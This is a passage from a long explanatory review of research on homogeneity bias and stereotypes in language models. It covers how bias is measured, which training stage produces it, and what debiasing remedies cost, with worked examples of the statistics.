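The first measure compares whole texts. An encoder, usually a smaller language model, turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and style. For two such lists, a and b, the similarity is

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

where a · b multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The value runs from −1 to 1, and identical texts score 1. Researchers calculate it for every pair of texts about a group and take the average.

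A similarity score like this means little without a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that models give nearly interchangeable answers to open-ended prompts. The original evidence included similarity scores of about 0.7, but much of that similarity comes from the answers' shared topic, language, length and tone. For example, a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief share all of these but express different ideas. Comparing two groups on otherwise identical prompts avoids most of this problem, since the shared features raise both groups' scores.

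The second measure, probability of differentiation, comes from research on how people perceive groups. It is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ:

P = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of each answer)

Suppose a model names the sport a person is playing, and for one group its answers are 70% basketball, 20% football and 10% tennis. The squares of these shares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, so P is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. For another group, four sports have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and P is 0.70. Two descriptions of people in the second group will differ 70% of the time, compared with 46% for the first group.

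This measure needs no encoder, but it works only for short answers that researchers can sort into categories. It also doesn't capture what the answers are. If a stereotype led a model to put half of the Black commuters on a bus while it put every White commuter in a car, the Black commuters would count as the more varied group.

### The first test, with 52,000 short texts

Lee and colleagues ran the first test in July 2023, on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their prompts combined eight groups, such as "Asian American woman", with 13 formats, such as a biography or a funny story. The model wrote 500 texts of about 30 words for each of the 104 prompts, or 52,000 in all.

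Texts about minorities were more alike than texts about White Americans. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations for African Americans, 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by 0.037 standard deviations. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the figure is 51%.

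The racial differences appeared with all seven encoding methods. The gender difference was less stable. In the main analysis, almost all of it came from texts about Hispanic Americans, and its direction for Asian and White Americans varied by encoding method.

The study's statistical tests make these results look more certain than they are. Each prompt's 500 texts form 124,750 pairs, which gave the analysis about 13 million similarity scores in total. The tests treated the pairs as independent, even though each text appears in 499 of them. With so many scores, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the size of each difference is more informative than its significance.

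Texts about minorities were more alike partly because they more often dealt with hardship. The two most similar stories about African American men, for example, both began "In a world divided by prejudice". But hardship wasn't the whole explanation, because texts about minorities were still more alike when only texts about hardship were compared, and when only texts without it were compared.

Lee and colleagues could not examine the training data, but they suggest two ways it might produce this bias. The data may contain fewer texts about minorities, and those texts may repeat the same stereotyped traits. To test the first idea, they propose comparing two models that differ only in whether their training text is balanced between groups.

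### Could the measuring model cause the effect?

An encoder learns from much the same kind of text as the model it is used to measure. If that text portrays minorities in stereotyped ways, the encoder may place any two texts about a minority close together, however different they are. Agreement among seven encodings does little to rule this out, because all the encoders could share the bias.

Lee and Lai (2024) did not use encoders in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*. They asked GPT-4 for a single word or phrase to complete sentences about 18 activities, such as what a person named Tanisha or Victoria was eating. They used 15 names for each of eight groups, and GPT-4 completed each sentence 50 times per name.

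There was no consistent difference between groups. White Americans were the more uniform group in eight to ten activities and the more varied group in eight to ten, depending on the comparison. For playing sport, the probability of differentiation was 0.72 for White names and 0.67 for Black names; for commuting, it was 0.13 and 0.40. Men were more uniform than women in nine activities and more varied in eight.

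Lee and Lai then replaced "person" with "individual" in the prompts, which should have made no difference. If the two runs differed only by chance, about 83% of the 72 group comparisons should have matched the original result within their margin of error, but only seven did. With thousands of completions per activity, the margins were probably narrow enough for a small change to count as a mismatch. The result therefore shows that the size of the gaps between groups is unstable, but not that the gaps usually changed direction.

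More open prompts, which let the model choose what to write about, produced one consistent pattern, in which stories about men varied more than stories about women. This fits the suggestion that a model falls back on a few stereotyped topics when the prompt doesn't set one. A test that pairs every name with a sport removes the choice of topic, so it may miss the main way stories become alike.

The two studies also differ in model, text length and how they signalled identity, so the encoder is only one possible reason for their different results. Researchers could test the encoder with matched pairs by taking finished stories, changing only the words "White American" to "African American", and measuring the similarity again. Any increase would come from the encoder, since the stories would otherwise be the same.

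### Uncertainty about each word

One possible mechanism is that a model has fewer likely words to choose from at each step when it writes about a minority. Lee and Jeon (2025) tested this idea in *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models*. They showed GPT-4 Turbo computer-generated faces of Black and White men and women, asked for 50-token stories, and recorded the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at each step. They summarised these with entropy:

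H = −Σ p log₂ p

If one token is certain, H is 0, and if two are equally likely, it is 1.

GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities were slightly more concentrated for Black people than for White people, and for women than for men. Llama 3.2 showed the same pattern, but the other two models tested did not. Some differences were in the opposite direction.

A later version of the paper, retitled *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain* (2025), reversed the conclusion. It tested six models and found homogeneity bias in how similar their texts were, but the models' uncertainty about each word differed very little between groups.

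Texts can be more alike without being more predictable word by word. If the next word in a story about one group is equally likely to be "prejudice" or "discrimination", and in a story about another group "prejudice" or "astronomy", both words are equally hard to predict, with an entropy of 1 bit. But the two possible stories about the first group will have nearly the same meaning. If this explains the results, raising the temperature will do little to make the stories more varied, because the model will choose more freely among words that lead to the same story. Lee and Jeon cite earlier work in which homogeneity bias persisted when researchers changed the settings that control how a model picks words.

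### Text about a group and text by its members

Some researchers and companies now ask models to answer surveys as members of a group, so the models' answers can be compared directly with people's. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) made this comparison with 3,200 participants and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as members of their own group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same open questions in the summer of 2023.

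The first proposed cause of poor imitation is that training text rarely shows who wrote it. People seldom state their own race or eyesight when they write about immigration, and a text that mentions someone is blind may well have a sighted writer. A model asked to speak as a blind person will therefore draw on what outsiders write about blind people. Asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border.

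The researchers checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of group members or to those of outsiders imitating them. They applied six similarity measures to each of four models, giving 24 comparisons per identity. When describing what it is like to belong to the group, models answering as a person with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 comparisons, and models answering as a non-binary person did so in 16.

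The highest count, 23 out of 24, was for White people, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to marginalised groups. This fits the explanation, because White Americans rarely mention their race, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. The effect depended on the task and disappeared when the models judged whether short messages were offensive.

Using names instead of group labels in the prompt partly reduced the problem. When the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man", the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants. People's names appear on text they wrote themselves, whereas group labels often appear in text written by someone else. The change helped less for White names.

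### Does training reward the likeliest answer?

The same study found that all four models gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. This is strong evidence that these models made groups too uniform, but not of homogeneity bias, because the flattening affected nearly every group, including White men.

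Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the training loss, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text. That would be true if the model had to make a single guess, but it learns probabilities, and its average loss is lowest when they match the real share of each answer. If 60% of a group's members answer yes to a question, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% has an average loss of about 0.67, compared with 1.85 for a model that gives it 99%. A model that learned the probabilities perfectly would reproduce the group's variety when sampled at temperature 1, though a model may still neglect subgroups too small to affect the average loss much.

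Post-training is a likelier cause. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short profiles of real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and asked them to predict each person's answers. She divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones, so a score of 1 means that both varied equally. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22. After supervised fine-tuning, a version of the same model scored 0.59, and later stages of post-training hardly changed this. Newer chatbots also scored below 1, with 0.65 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

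Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so the loss alone can't explain the drop. But the examples change from text by many writers to model answers in a consistent style, which may teach the model to give one standard reply. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained model received the survey as plain text and the others received it as a chat. A score above 1 may also reflect random mistakes rather than a good grasp of how people differ.

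Some loss of spread is normal when a model always gives its most likely answer, and raising the temperature to 1 should restore the missing answers. But for the most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained further on real survey answers, raising the temperature changed only 3.7% of predictions and moved the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. The model had come to put nearly all the probability on a single answer, even for people who disagree with each other.

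Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature further, to 1.4. Its answers then contained as many different words as people's, but many of the words were nonsense, and the answers were still less varied than people's on the other measures.

Unlike the 2023 results, Ziaei's figures differ greatly between groups. The most accurate model kept 70% to 87% of the spread in real answers for Western, rich and democratic countries, but only 11% for Nigeria. This shows homogeneity bias fairly directly, because it compares the model's answers with real ones and needs no encoder. However, the result rests on six questions, and a smaller family of models showed only a small gap between the two kinds of country at every stage of training.

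### Flatter groups with sharper differences between them

Flattening within groups also makes group membership look more important than it is. The share of the variation in answers that a group label explains is

differences between groups / (differences between groups + differences within groups)

with both terms measured as variances. Suppose that political views explain 10% of the variation in an attitude, for instance with a variance of 1 between groups and 9 within them. If a model keeps the gaps between groups but halves the spread within each, the variance within groups falls to 2.25 and the share rises to 1 / 3.25, or 31%. If it also doubles the gaps, the share reaches 4 / 6.25, or 64%.

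In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models answer American and international surveys as people with given characteristics. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real respondents' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

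The typical effect was much weaker. When models gave one answer per person, the median increase in the share of variation that group membership explained was between 3 and 14 percentage points. Some of that increase may come from sample size, because the human figures are based on tens of thousands of people and the models' on about 100 simulated people per question. With seven groups and 100 people, group membership would explain about 6% of the variation by chance alone, which is too little to account for a rise from 10% to over 60%.

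Models did better when asked for the whole distribution of answers than when asked for one person's answer at a time. Chen and colleagues found that models closely matched the overall pattern of American answers when the models stated what percentage of people would choose each option. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites an earlier study with a similar result. A model may therefore have better information about a group's variety than its imitations of individual people suggest. Even so, the models usually still exaggerated how much the group label mattered.

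Language models also produce too little variety when they imitate specific people rather than typical members of a group. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated people varied less than the real people they represented on 154 of 164 measures.

Whether a model exaggerates or shrinks the differences between groups can depend on how the prompt describes a person, so testing only one style of prompt can mislead. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared countries using four models and three kinds of prompt. When the prompt gave only a person's country, differences between countries were 1.8 to 5 times as large as in real surveys. When it added a detailed description of personality, beliefs and lifestyle, the differences were only 14% to 59% of their real size. The researchers had drawn those details without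 regard to country, which probably explains part of the shrinkage.

### Stereotypes about abstract images

Surveys cover topics on which groups are known to differ, so a model may be overstating a real difference. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a Stanford study from July 2026, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg largely avoided this problem by using 12 inkblots and abstract artworks with no agreed meaning. In one task, 300 people named objects, ideas and a feeling that an image brought to mind. In the other, separate sets of 300 people predicted what two opposing groups would say, such as Republicans and Democrats, or morning people and night people. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B also did both tasks.

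The researchers then had a language model guess which of the two groups each set of words came from or described. An accuracy of 50% means that the model could not tell the groups apart. The ranges cover five pairs of groups and two guessing models.

| Who produced the words | Answering for themselves, or in the role of a group member | Predicting a group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46.0–60.0% | 57.4–79.0% |
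| GPT-4o mini | 50.5–82.8% | 71.0–99.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.6–83.6% | 71.5–97.2% |

Members of opposing groups saw much the same range of things in the images, but people predicted moderate differences between them, and the models usually predicted much larger ones. The content of the models' predictions also had little to do with what group members had actually said, so Zhao and colleagues call the stereotypes hallucinated, not just exaggerated.

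The task falsely stated that research had found significant variation between the groups, which encouraged answers that differed by group. People and models both received this statement, so it can't easily explain why the models' answers differed more, unless it influenced the models more. Running the task without the false statement would show how much of the effect depends on it.

Both models were small and already old when the study appeared, and larger models might do better. More information about individuals helped only a little. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini a participant's own answers to some images and asked it to predict the rest, its predictions for different people were still more alike than those people's real answers.

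## Can a bias be traced to one stage of training?

Most of the studies described so far tested finished models, and a finished model's answers don't show at which stage of training it learned a bias. Developers need to know the stage because repeating pretraining costs far more than changing post-training.

### What would count as evidence

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Running the same test on each copy shows when a score changed but not why, because a model's grammar, vocabulary and knowledge all improve at the same time.

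To find a cause, researchers compare models that differ in only one ingredient, such as the source of the text. They also need copies trained with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random starting values and the order in which it reads its data. If changing the ingredient shifts a score no more than changing the seed does, the ingredient may have had no effect.

A correlation between a model's behaviour and its corpus is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the corpus. Nadkarni and colleagues reduced gender bias by swapping pronouns and repeating a stretch of pretraining, and they used the same method to study how models learn facts. Earlier work had shown that models know a fact better when its two terms, such as "France" and "Paris", often appear in the same document. The team replaced documents containing both terms in the stretch of training just before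 a model learned each fact. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when the team replaced every document that mentioned either term. The experiment therefore showed that co-occurrence was a cause but only part of the explanation, neither of which a correlation could have shown.

### Stereotype scores across 780 checkpoints

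In November 2026, Yahia and colleagues published the most detailed study of this kind. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, mainly from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families with public training data. The OLMo 2 checkpoints ran from the start of pretraining to the end of post-training.

Stereotype scores rose early and then levelled off. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the steepest rise came in the first 6.8% of pretraining. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, the score on CrowS-Pairs rose from 46% before training to 56% after 10,000 steps and 58% after 20,000 steps, about 1% of the full run. Mid-training and post-training changed the overall score little, although scores for some types of bias shifted slightly.

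The scores rose as the model got better at predicting the last word of a passage. The two measures had a correlation of 0.96 over the first ten checkpoints of the main run, but any two quantities that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly.

The score before training also raises a problem with the test. An untrained model knows no stereotypes, yet it scored 21% on pairs about religion and 27% on pairs about sexual orientation, far from the 50% that is supposed to mean no preference. The likely reason is the adjustment for length. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so two sentences with ten tokens each get the same total, around −115 with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The researchers divide this total by the sentence's length in bytes, which in English is roughly its number of characters. If one sentence has "Jewish" where the other has "Christian",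 they might be 50 and 53 characters long, which gives

−115 / 50 = −2.30 and −115 / 53 = −2.17

An untrained model favours the longer of two sentences, whatever they mean, so it will appear to oppose stereotypes if the stereotyped sentences tend to contain the shorter group name. After 21,000 training steps, the model scored 39% on religion, up 18 points from its untrained score. A score below 50% is usually read as leaning against stereotypes, but the model had moved towards them during training. The change from the untrained score is therefore more informative than the distance from 50%.

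### Word associations in the corpus

Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes so early because a stereotype is partly a pattern of words that occur together, and such patterns are what a model learns first. To test this, they measured how strongly the pretraining text linked the words in each test sentence, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ (times v appears near u) × (words in the corpus) / ((count of u) × (count of v)) ]

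"Near" means within 40 words. The researchers also add 1 to each count, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

One test pair says that Italy is full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. Suppose that a corpus of a million words contains "Italy" 1,000 times, "lazy" 500 times and "diligent" 250 times, and that "lazy" appears near "Italy" 8 times and "diligent" once. Leaving out the added 1s,

PMI(Italy, lazy) = log₂ (8 × 1,000,000 / (1,000 × 500)) = log₂ 16 = 4

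PMI(Italy, diligent) = log₂ (1 × 1,000,000 / (1,000 × 250)) = log₂ 4 = 2

The difference is 2, so "lazy" is four times as likely as "diligent" to appear near "Italy", after adjusting for how common each word is.

The researchers calculated this difference for every pair and compared it with the model's preference, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. Before training there was no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onwards the correlation was positive and significant on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, in both OLMo 2 and Pythia. In OLMo 2 it lasted through post-training.

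PMI is a crude measure of what a text claims, because it counts "Italians are not lazy" as a link between Italy and laziness. The result is also a correlation. The pronoun experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues makes a causal explanation more plausible, since changing which words occurred together changed the bias. However, that experiment covered only gender and professions.

### Data recipes and random seeds

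If models learn stereotypes from their pretraining text, changing the text should change the scores. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of one billion parameters that differed only in their data recipe, and found no consistent pattern. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Mixing two corpora also gave erratic results on StereoSet:

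| Share of text from DCLM-Baseline (the rest from Dolma) | Stereotype score on StereoSet |
|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 61.9% |

The team reads these results as evidence that the effect of data depends on the corpus and the type of bias. But each recipe's score came from a single model, so chance may explain much of the difference between results. Among ten Pythia models that differed only in their seed, overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by up to 3.9 points, about as much as the largest of these filtering effects. Those models were smaller, so the spread may differ for the recipe models.

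Scores for particular types of bias varied even more. For stereotypes about physical appearance, scores from different seeds spanned 19.4 points. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs of this type, so 19.4 points is 14 pairs. Ten models choosing at random on each pair would typically span about 18 points. To show that removing some source raised bias about appearance, a study would therefore need many more test sentences and several seeds for each recipe.

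### Looking inside the model

A score can stay the same while the process behind it changes, so Yahia and colleagues also examined the models' internal states, using a method called activation patching. They added random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", which weakened the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the original internal state at one position and layer at a time, and calculated

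share recovered = (restored preference − disrupted preference) / (original preference − disrupted preference)

If the preference was 0.10 at first, 0.02 with noise and 0.06 after one state was restored, that state recovered half of it.

The states that mattered were in much the same places before and after post-training in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. A state copied from the pretrained model into the post-trained one also worked about as well as the post-trained model's own state. The strength of the preferences changed somewhat. For professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

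Finding where a model stores information about a stereotype does not show that the information drives its output. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) identified a small set of neurons in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 that a classifier could use to recognise stereotyped sentences, but switching those neurons off hardly changed how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. Patching is better evidence because it measures an effect on the model's own preferences.

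### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the two stages more directly. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, separately on two collections of example instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three seeds for each combination, giving twelve models.

They tested 32 cognitive biases, most of them unrelated to social groups. To test for anchoring, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, either with no hint or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between its two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

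If fine-tuning caused the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar scores, whereas if pretraining caused them, models with the same pretrained base should have similar scores. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between points.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
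|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Grouping the models by pretrained model separated them better than grouping them by fine-tuning data, and fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. But the groups still overlapped a good deal. The silhouette score, which approaches 1 when groups are clearly separate, was only 0.10 for pretrained model and 0.03 for fine-tuning data.

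The two pretrained models also differ in architecture, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining text alone caused the result. The researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how much fine-tuning could change the models.

A bias may not be traceable to a single stage of training. Itzhak and colleagues tested the original versions of OLMo and T5 for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before fine-tuning, both models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). Afterwards, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The bias became visible only after fine-tuning, but when the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most models kept the direction of bias associated with their pretrained base. They infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out, though one could equally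 say that the two stages produced it together.

### "We are" and "They are"

Later training clearly affected models' favouritism towards their own group. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used a classifier to label each one positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could simply continue those words, 52 wrote positive sentences more often after "We are" than after "They are".

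Pooled across these models, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.93 times as high after "We are" as after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 2.15 times as high after "They are". In human-written web text, the ratios were 1.68 and 1.70. Most individual models did not differ significantly from the human average, so the bias looks largely like imitation of their training text. Many "We are" sentences on the web, for instance, come from companies advertising themselves.

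Models with instruction or preference training usually had smaller gaps. In matched comparisons within model families, instruction tuning reduced negativity about "them" but not positivity about "us", while preference training reduced both. But the preference-trained models received a different prompt, which may account for some of their reductions.

The team then trained several models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds ratios rose from about 1.8 to 4.6 for positive sentences about "us" and to 6.5 for negative sentences about "them". When the researchers removed all positive "us" sentences and negative "them" sentences from the tweets before training GPT-2, its bias ended up close to or below its starting level. Further training can therefore greatly increase this bias, and curating the text can prevent the increase. GPT-2 is a tiny model from 2019, and the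 same amount of text may affect larger models less.

### Rejecting a stereotype and acting on it

A model can also appear unbiased after post-training because the test uses the wrong kind of question. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard tests. When a BBQ question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

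They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can and psychologists compare their speed on stereotyped and unstereotyped pairings. The model instead gets a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group labels after each. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives the score for a test of school subjects as, in effect,

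(share of "girl" words that are humanities) + (share of "boy" words that are sciences) − 1

In one reply, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to girls and seven to boys. Five of the girls' subjects were humanities and five of the boys' were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no bias and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. Across eight models, associations were biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

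The models also made choices that matched these associations. When asked whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management, GPT-4 tended to choose Julia for the wedding workshop. Yet it overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people.

Training can produce this result without the model holding a hidden belief. Pretraining links "Julia" more closely with "wedding" than with "management". Post-training then makes certain answers less likely when a request resembles its examples, and a blunt statement about women resembles them far more than a question about workshops does. The association remains, and it can determine the answer when nothing in the request triggers the trained response. The same process may explain why the models described African Americans favourably but judged speakers of their dialect harshly.

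Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found evidence for this account in Llama 3. They compared the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model with its post-trained version. Post-training cut agreement with statements linking "black" to crime, weapons or unpleasant things from 50% to 8%. But in word association tasks, the share of answers that made those links rose from 64% to 91%.

Post-training had made a smaller Llama 3 model represent the words "black" and "white" in these tasks as colours, not races. When the researchers inserted an internal state taken from a prompt about race, biased answers fell from 97% to 71%. They conclude that the model's safeguards didn't operate because it had not represented the words as references to race.

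A less worrying explanation is that the model was responding to the colours themselves, since English links black with gloom. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colours, the biased share was 39%, below the 50% expected by chance. Studies that use "black" and "white" as labels may therefore overstate racial bias, though this objection doesn't apply to the names Julia and Ben.

Reasoning before answering weakens some of these associations. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes.

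| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI figures compare two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of that drop. Reasoning did not produce a similar reduction for words such as "cause", which is neutral but often appears near words for bad things, so reasoning doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. More likely, some models detect a stereotype while reasoning and then respond as they were taught to in post-training. The effect was strongest for race and guilt, an obvious stereotype, and almost absent for "dark" and "light" skin.

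In a study first released in March 2025, Lee and Lai used the length of a model's reasoning as a rough counterpart to human reaction time. Most of the five reasoning models they tested wrote more when the task required pairings that broke a stereotype, but one wrote less. Length is hard to interpret because a model may write more when a pairing is unfamiliar or when it stops to discuss the stereotype.

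Psychologists disagree about what the human test measures, too. According to Apsel and Jones, the traditional view is that it reveals unconscious attitudes, while a newer view is that it mostly reflects which things people have often encountered together. The newer view suits language models better because it doesn't require them to have attitudes.

Models can also rate a judgement as unfair when it resembles their own. *Uprzedzony jak… AI?* (Mielnik, 2026), an article on a Polish technology site, describes an experiment by Nykko Vitali and Mahzarin Banaji of Harvard. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated how likely it was that a man, rather than a woman, had performed an operation, and their estimates were close to people's. When a fictional person made such a judgement, Claude gave that person the lowest possible rating for fairness, and GPT-4o usually gave 2 out of 7. People gave about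 3. The inconsistency is therefore partly human, and it may arise because likelihood and fairness are separate questions, so a statistically reasonable estimate can still seem unfair to voice.

### Is pretraining the only stage that matters?

Yahia and colleagues found that the post-training these open models had received left their preferences between paired sentences largely unchanged. They conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining, which is a broader claim than their results support, because they did not test post-training designed to change those preferences.

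Other behaviour changed a great deal after pretraining. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo 3 write about women far more often, and Ferrara and colleagues found that preference training on biased votes made the models they tested use women's names far more often. These results are compatible with a flat stereotype score because sentence pairs measure how a model predicts ordinary text, while post-training mainly changes how it responds to requests. A test without requests will therefore miss much of the effect.

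Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, which requires answers, but early checkpoints of the two smaller OLMo 2 models tended to choose the same letter whatever the question. BBQ spreads stereotyped, opposite and "unknown" answers evenly across the three letters, so a model that always answered A would pick as many stereotyped answers as opposite ones and get a bias score of zero. This preference for certain letters persisted after post-training, so BBQ can't show whether the models' answers became fairer.

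The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the team examined the internals of only models with 1 to 1.5 billion. Larger models with longer post-training may behave differently, as the contrast between Claude and Gemini in the word test suggests. The companies that make these models don't release checkpoints from each stage of training, so outside researchers can't tell which stage caused that contrast.

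Some biases may not be in any checkpoint. In a hiring game run by Wu and colleagues, models came to favour invented groups for particular jobs after a few early successes within a single game. Checkpoints could show when a model acquired a tendency to stick with early successes, but the preference for one group over another formed only during the game.

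## What reduces bias, and what does each remedy cost?

Chapman University recommends diverse training data, tools that detect bias, continuous monitoring after release, and human oversight of important decisions. Its list leaves out changes to the training procedure, which Gallegos and colleagues include. They sort remedies by whether a developer changes the data, the training procedure, the way the finished model picks words, or the text it produces.

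### Adding and reweighting data

The most direct way to correct an imbalance is to collect more text by or about the underrepresented group. This helps only if the new text doesn't have the same faults as the existing text, such as unfair ratings.

When there is no more text to collect, developers can reweight what they have, so that each example from the smaller group counts for more in the loss. To give 50 examples the same total weight as 950, a developer would count each of the 50 ten times and each of the 950 about 0.53 times. The cost is noise. For estimating an overall average, the usual measure of how much information weighted examples provide is

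(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (950 × 0.53² + 50 × 10²) ≈ 190

The 1,000 examples now provide about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones would, and an unusual example from the smaller group counts 19 times as much as one from the larger group.

There is little evidence that rebalancing pretraining text reliably reduces bias in recent models. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 data recipes and found no consistent effect on stereotype scores.

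Post-training collections are far smaller, so they take less work to balance. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, examined 110,295 safety examples used to post-train OLMo 3. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, which were 34% rarer for disability than for gender. They think this helps explain why the models they tested favoured women and Black job candidates but penalised disabled ones. They did not test this explanation by retraining a model on a balanced collection.

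### Swapping group terms

In counterfactual data augmentation, a program finds sentences with words that refer to a group and adds a copy of each with those words swapped for another group's. For each sentence about a male engineer, it adds one about a female engineer, so "engineer" appears equally often with both genders. The strongest evidence for swapping is the pronoun experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues, which reduced gender bias in OLMo 2.

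Other results are weaker. In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model. Its stereotype score for gender fell from 65.6% to 63.3%, and its score for race hardly changed. They reported no results for larger models, which they consider expensive to retrain in this way.

Swapping also creates false statements. "Women could not vote in 1900" becomes "Men could not vote in 1900", and training on both versions makes a model less accurate about history. A list of paired words also misses subtler differences. If articles about female politicians dwell on their clothes, swapping the pronouns produces similar articles about men without adding any coverage of women's policies.

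Fine-tuning on a few examples costs much less than repeating pretraining, but the improvement may not carry over to other tests. In *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models*, Kazi, Inani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, on questions made from CrowS-Pairs. The fine-tuned model chose stereotyped answers about race on StereoSet 12% of the time, down from 41%. But when they trained on StereoSet and tested on CrowS-Pairs, stereotyped answers became more common for six of the nine types of bias.

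### Training for the worst-off group

At the labelling stage, developers can preserve annotators' disagreements or correct for a leaning that annotators share. At the training stage, they can change what the model tries to achieve. Instead of the average loss, which favours large groups, group-robust training minimises

the largest, over all groups g, of (average loss on group g)

In practice, the procedure gives each group a weight and keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss.

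The earlier two-group example shows the trade-off. One group supplies 95% of the data, and a certain word is the right continuation 90% of the time for that group but 20% of the time for the other. The model can't tell the two groups apart.

| Training aim | Probability given to the word | Larger group's loss | Smaller group's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 86.5% | 0.33 | 1.63 | 0.40 |
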